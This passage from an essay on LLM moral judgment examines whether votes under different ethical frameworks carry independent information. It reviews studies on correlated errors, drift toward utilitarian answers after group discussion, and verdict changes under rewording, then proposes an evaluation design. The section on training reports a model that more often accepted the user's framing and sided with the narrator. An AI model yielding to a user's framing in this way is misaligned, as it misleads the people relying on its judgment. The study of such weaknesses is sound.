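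The scores for the five theories were also closely correlated, from 0.55 (deontology and utilitarianism) to 0.83 (justice and virtue). If their errors were correlated to the same degree, five votes would be worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent ones. This is probably an underestimate, because the theories really do agree about many everyday quarrels. But the prompt made shared errors likely by requiring all five scores in one answer, along with a rating of how moral the public would think the behaviour, so one general impression could have shaped every score.

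### Votes after a discussion

Letting the voters talk first might help, as it does in the moral parliament. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of discussion on six models. Copies of one model discussed a dilemma in pairs or threes for six rounds, trying to agree. Each copy rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, and the team compared these ratings with those the same model gave alone.

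Discussion made the models more likely to accept harm. In dilemmas about directly harming someone, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 80% greater in groups. For indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, there was no significant change. All six models shifted, Gemma 3 the most and GPT-4.1 only in groups of three.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because people pay more attention to consequences when they decide together. Keshmirian and colleagues found different patterns in the models. Some became less sensitive to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

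An engineer who takes votes after such a discussion would therefore count a drift towards utilitarian answers as agreement. Every copy received the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one copy argued as a Kantian and another as a utilitarian. Recording each vote before and after the discussion would reveal any drift and take little extra work.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

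A vote is worth little if retelling the same facts reverses it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,939 recent dilemmas from the Reddit forum behind *Scruples* while keeping the conflict the same. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
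|---|---|
| None (same question asked again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A remark that presents the narrator in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first or third person, without the forum's style | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

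Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again. Changing the point of view or the format of the question made a much larger difference, although neither changes what anyone did. When the models received only the story, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and many answers offered sympathy and advice without blaming anyone. A second model had to sort these free-form answers into categories, so sorting errors may account for some of the 55%.

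Repeated samples are a poor test of a vote. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three samples on 96% of the dilemmas, but moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of its verdicts on a smaller set.

In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

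Rewording a dilemma has about as large an effect as changing the moral framework. An and Du's three frameworks disagreed on 25% of their dilemmas, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed 24% of verdicts by retelling the story. The two studies used different dilemmas, models and answer formats, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence. Still, when two framework votes differ, an engineer should check whether the frameworks or the wording of the two prompts caused the difference.

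### Firmer answers that are no more accurate

Training can also make verdicts more consistent without making them better, as happened in the October 2026 experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. The team took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each dilemma under each of five frameworks. It then judged the arguments against one another, and training rewarded the winning arguments but did not directly reward consistency.

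| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Replies that sided with whichever party was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The team suggest that the more decisive model was also easier to lead because a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the nearest available premise, which is the user's. They ran each version of the training only once, on one small model, but two variants of the method produced the same split between steadiness and accuracy.

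Training also made the arguments from the five frameworks sound more alike. The team measured 101 features of style, and 86% of them moved in the same direction under all five frameworks. The model used "must" and "should" more often and made fewer concessions. It also used less Kantian vocabulary, even when arguing as a Kantian. A reader could easily mistake five confident arguments in the same voice for five independent opinions.

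### Testing whether framework votes carry independent information

Researchers could measure how much a framework vote adds by testing a model on cases that specialists in utilitarianism and deontology have already judged, such as Ruth's promise to her uncle. They would ask the model for its verdict with no framework named, and then under each framework in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another.

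Cases where the specialists disagree would show whether a vote ever departs from the model's default. Suppose there are 100 such cases, with the following results for deontology.

| The model's default verdict | Cases | Deontological votes that match the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the deontologists | 30 | 28 |
| Matches the utilitarians | 70 | 22 |

The model is right in 50 of the 100 cases, but in only 31% of the 70 where the correct answer differs from its default. A model that always repeated its default would get the other 30 right and all 70 of these wrong, so accuracy on the 70 shows how much naming the framework helps.

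Cases on which the specialists agree would show whether the model makes the same mistakes under different frameworks. If the model is wrong 20% of the time under each theory and the mistakes are independent, it should be wrong under both in about 4% of cases, or 12 out of 300. If it is wrong under both in 45, the correlation between the mistakes is about 0.69, and the two votes are worth about 1.2 independent votes. Part of that correlation could arise because some cases are hard for any model. To estimate how much, the researchers would have one model answer as a utilitarian and a different model answer as a deontologist. If those two models are both wrong in only 20 cases, most of the single model's joint mistakes beyond the expected 12 probably come from using the same weights for both theories.

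Each case should also appear in both the first and the third person. If a vote changes more often with the point of view than with the framework, it mostly reflects style.

The last comparison would be between the framework votes and three ordinary answers from the same model, each given to a different wording of the question that names no framework. If the framework votes predict the specialists' verdicts no better than those answers do, an engineer gains nothing by collecting the votes, whichever voting rule is used.
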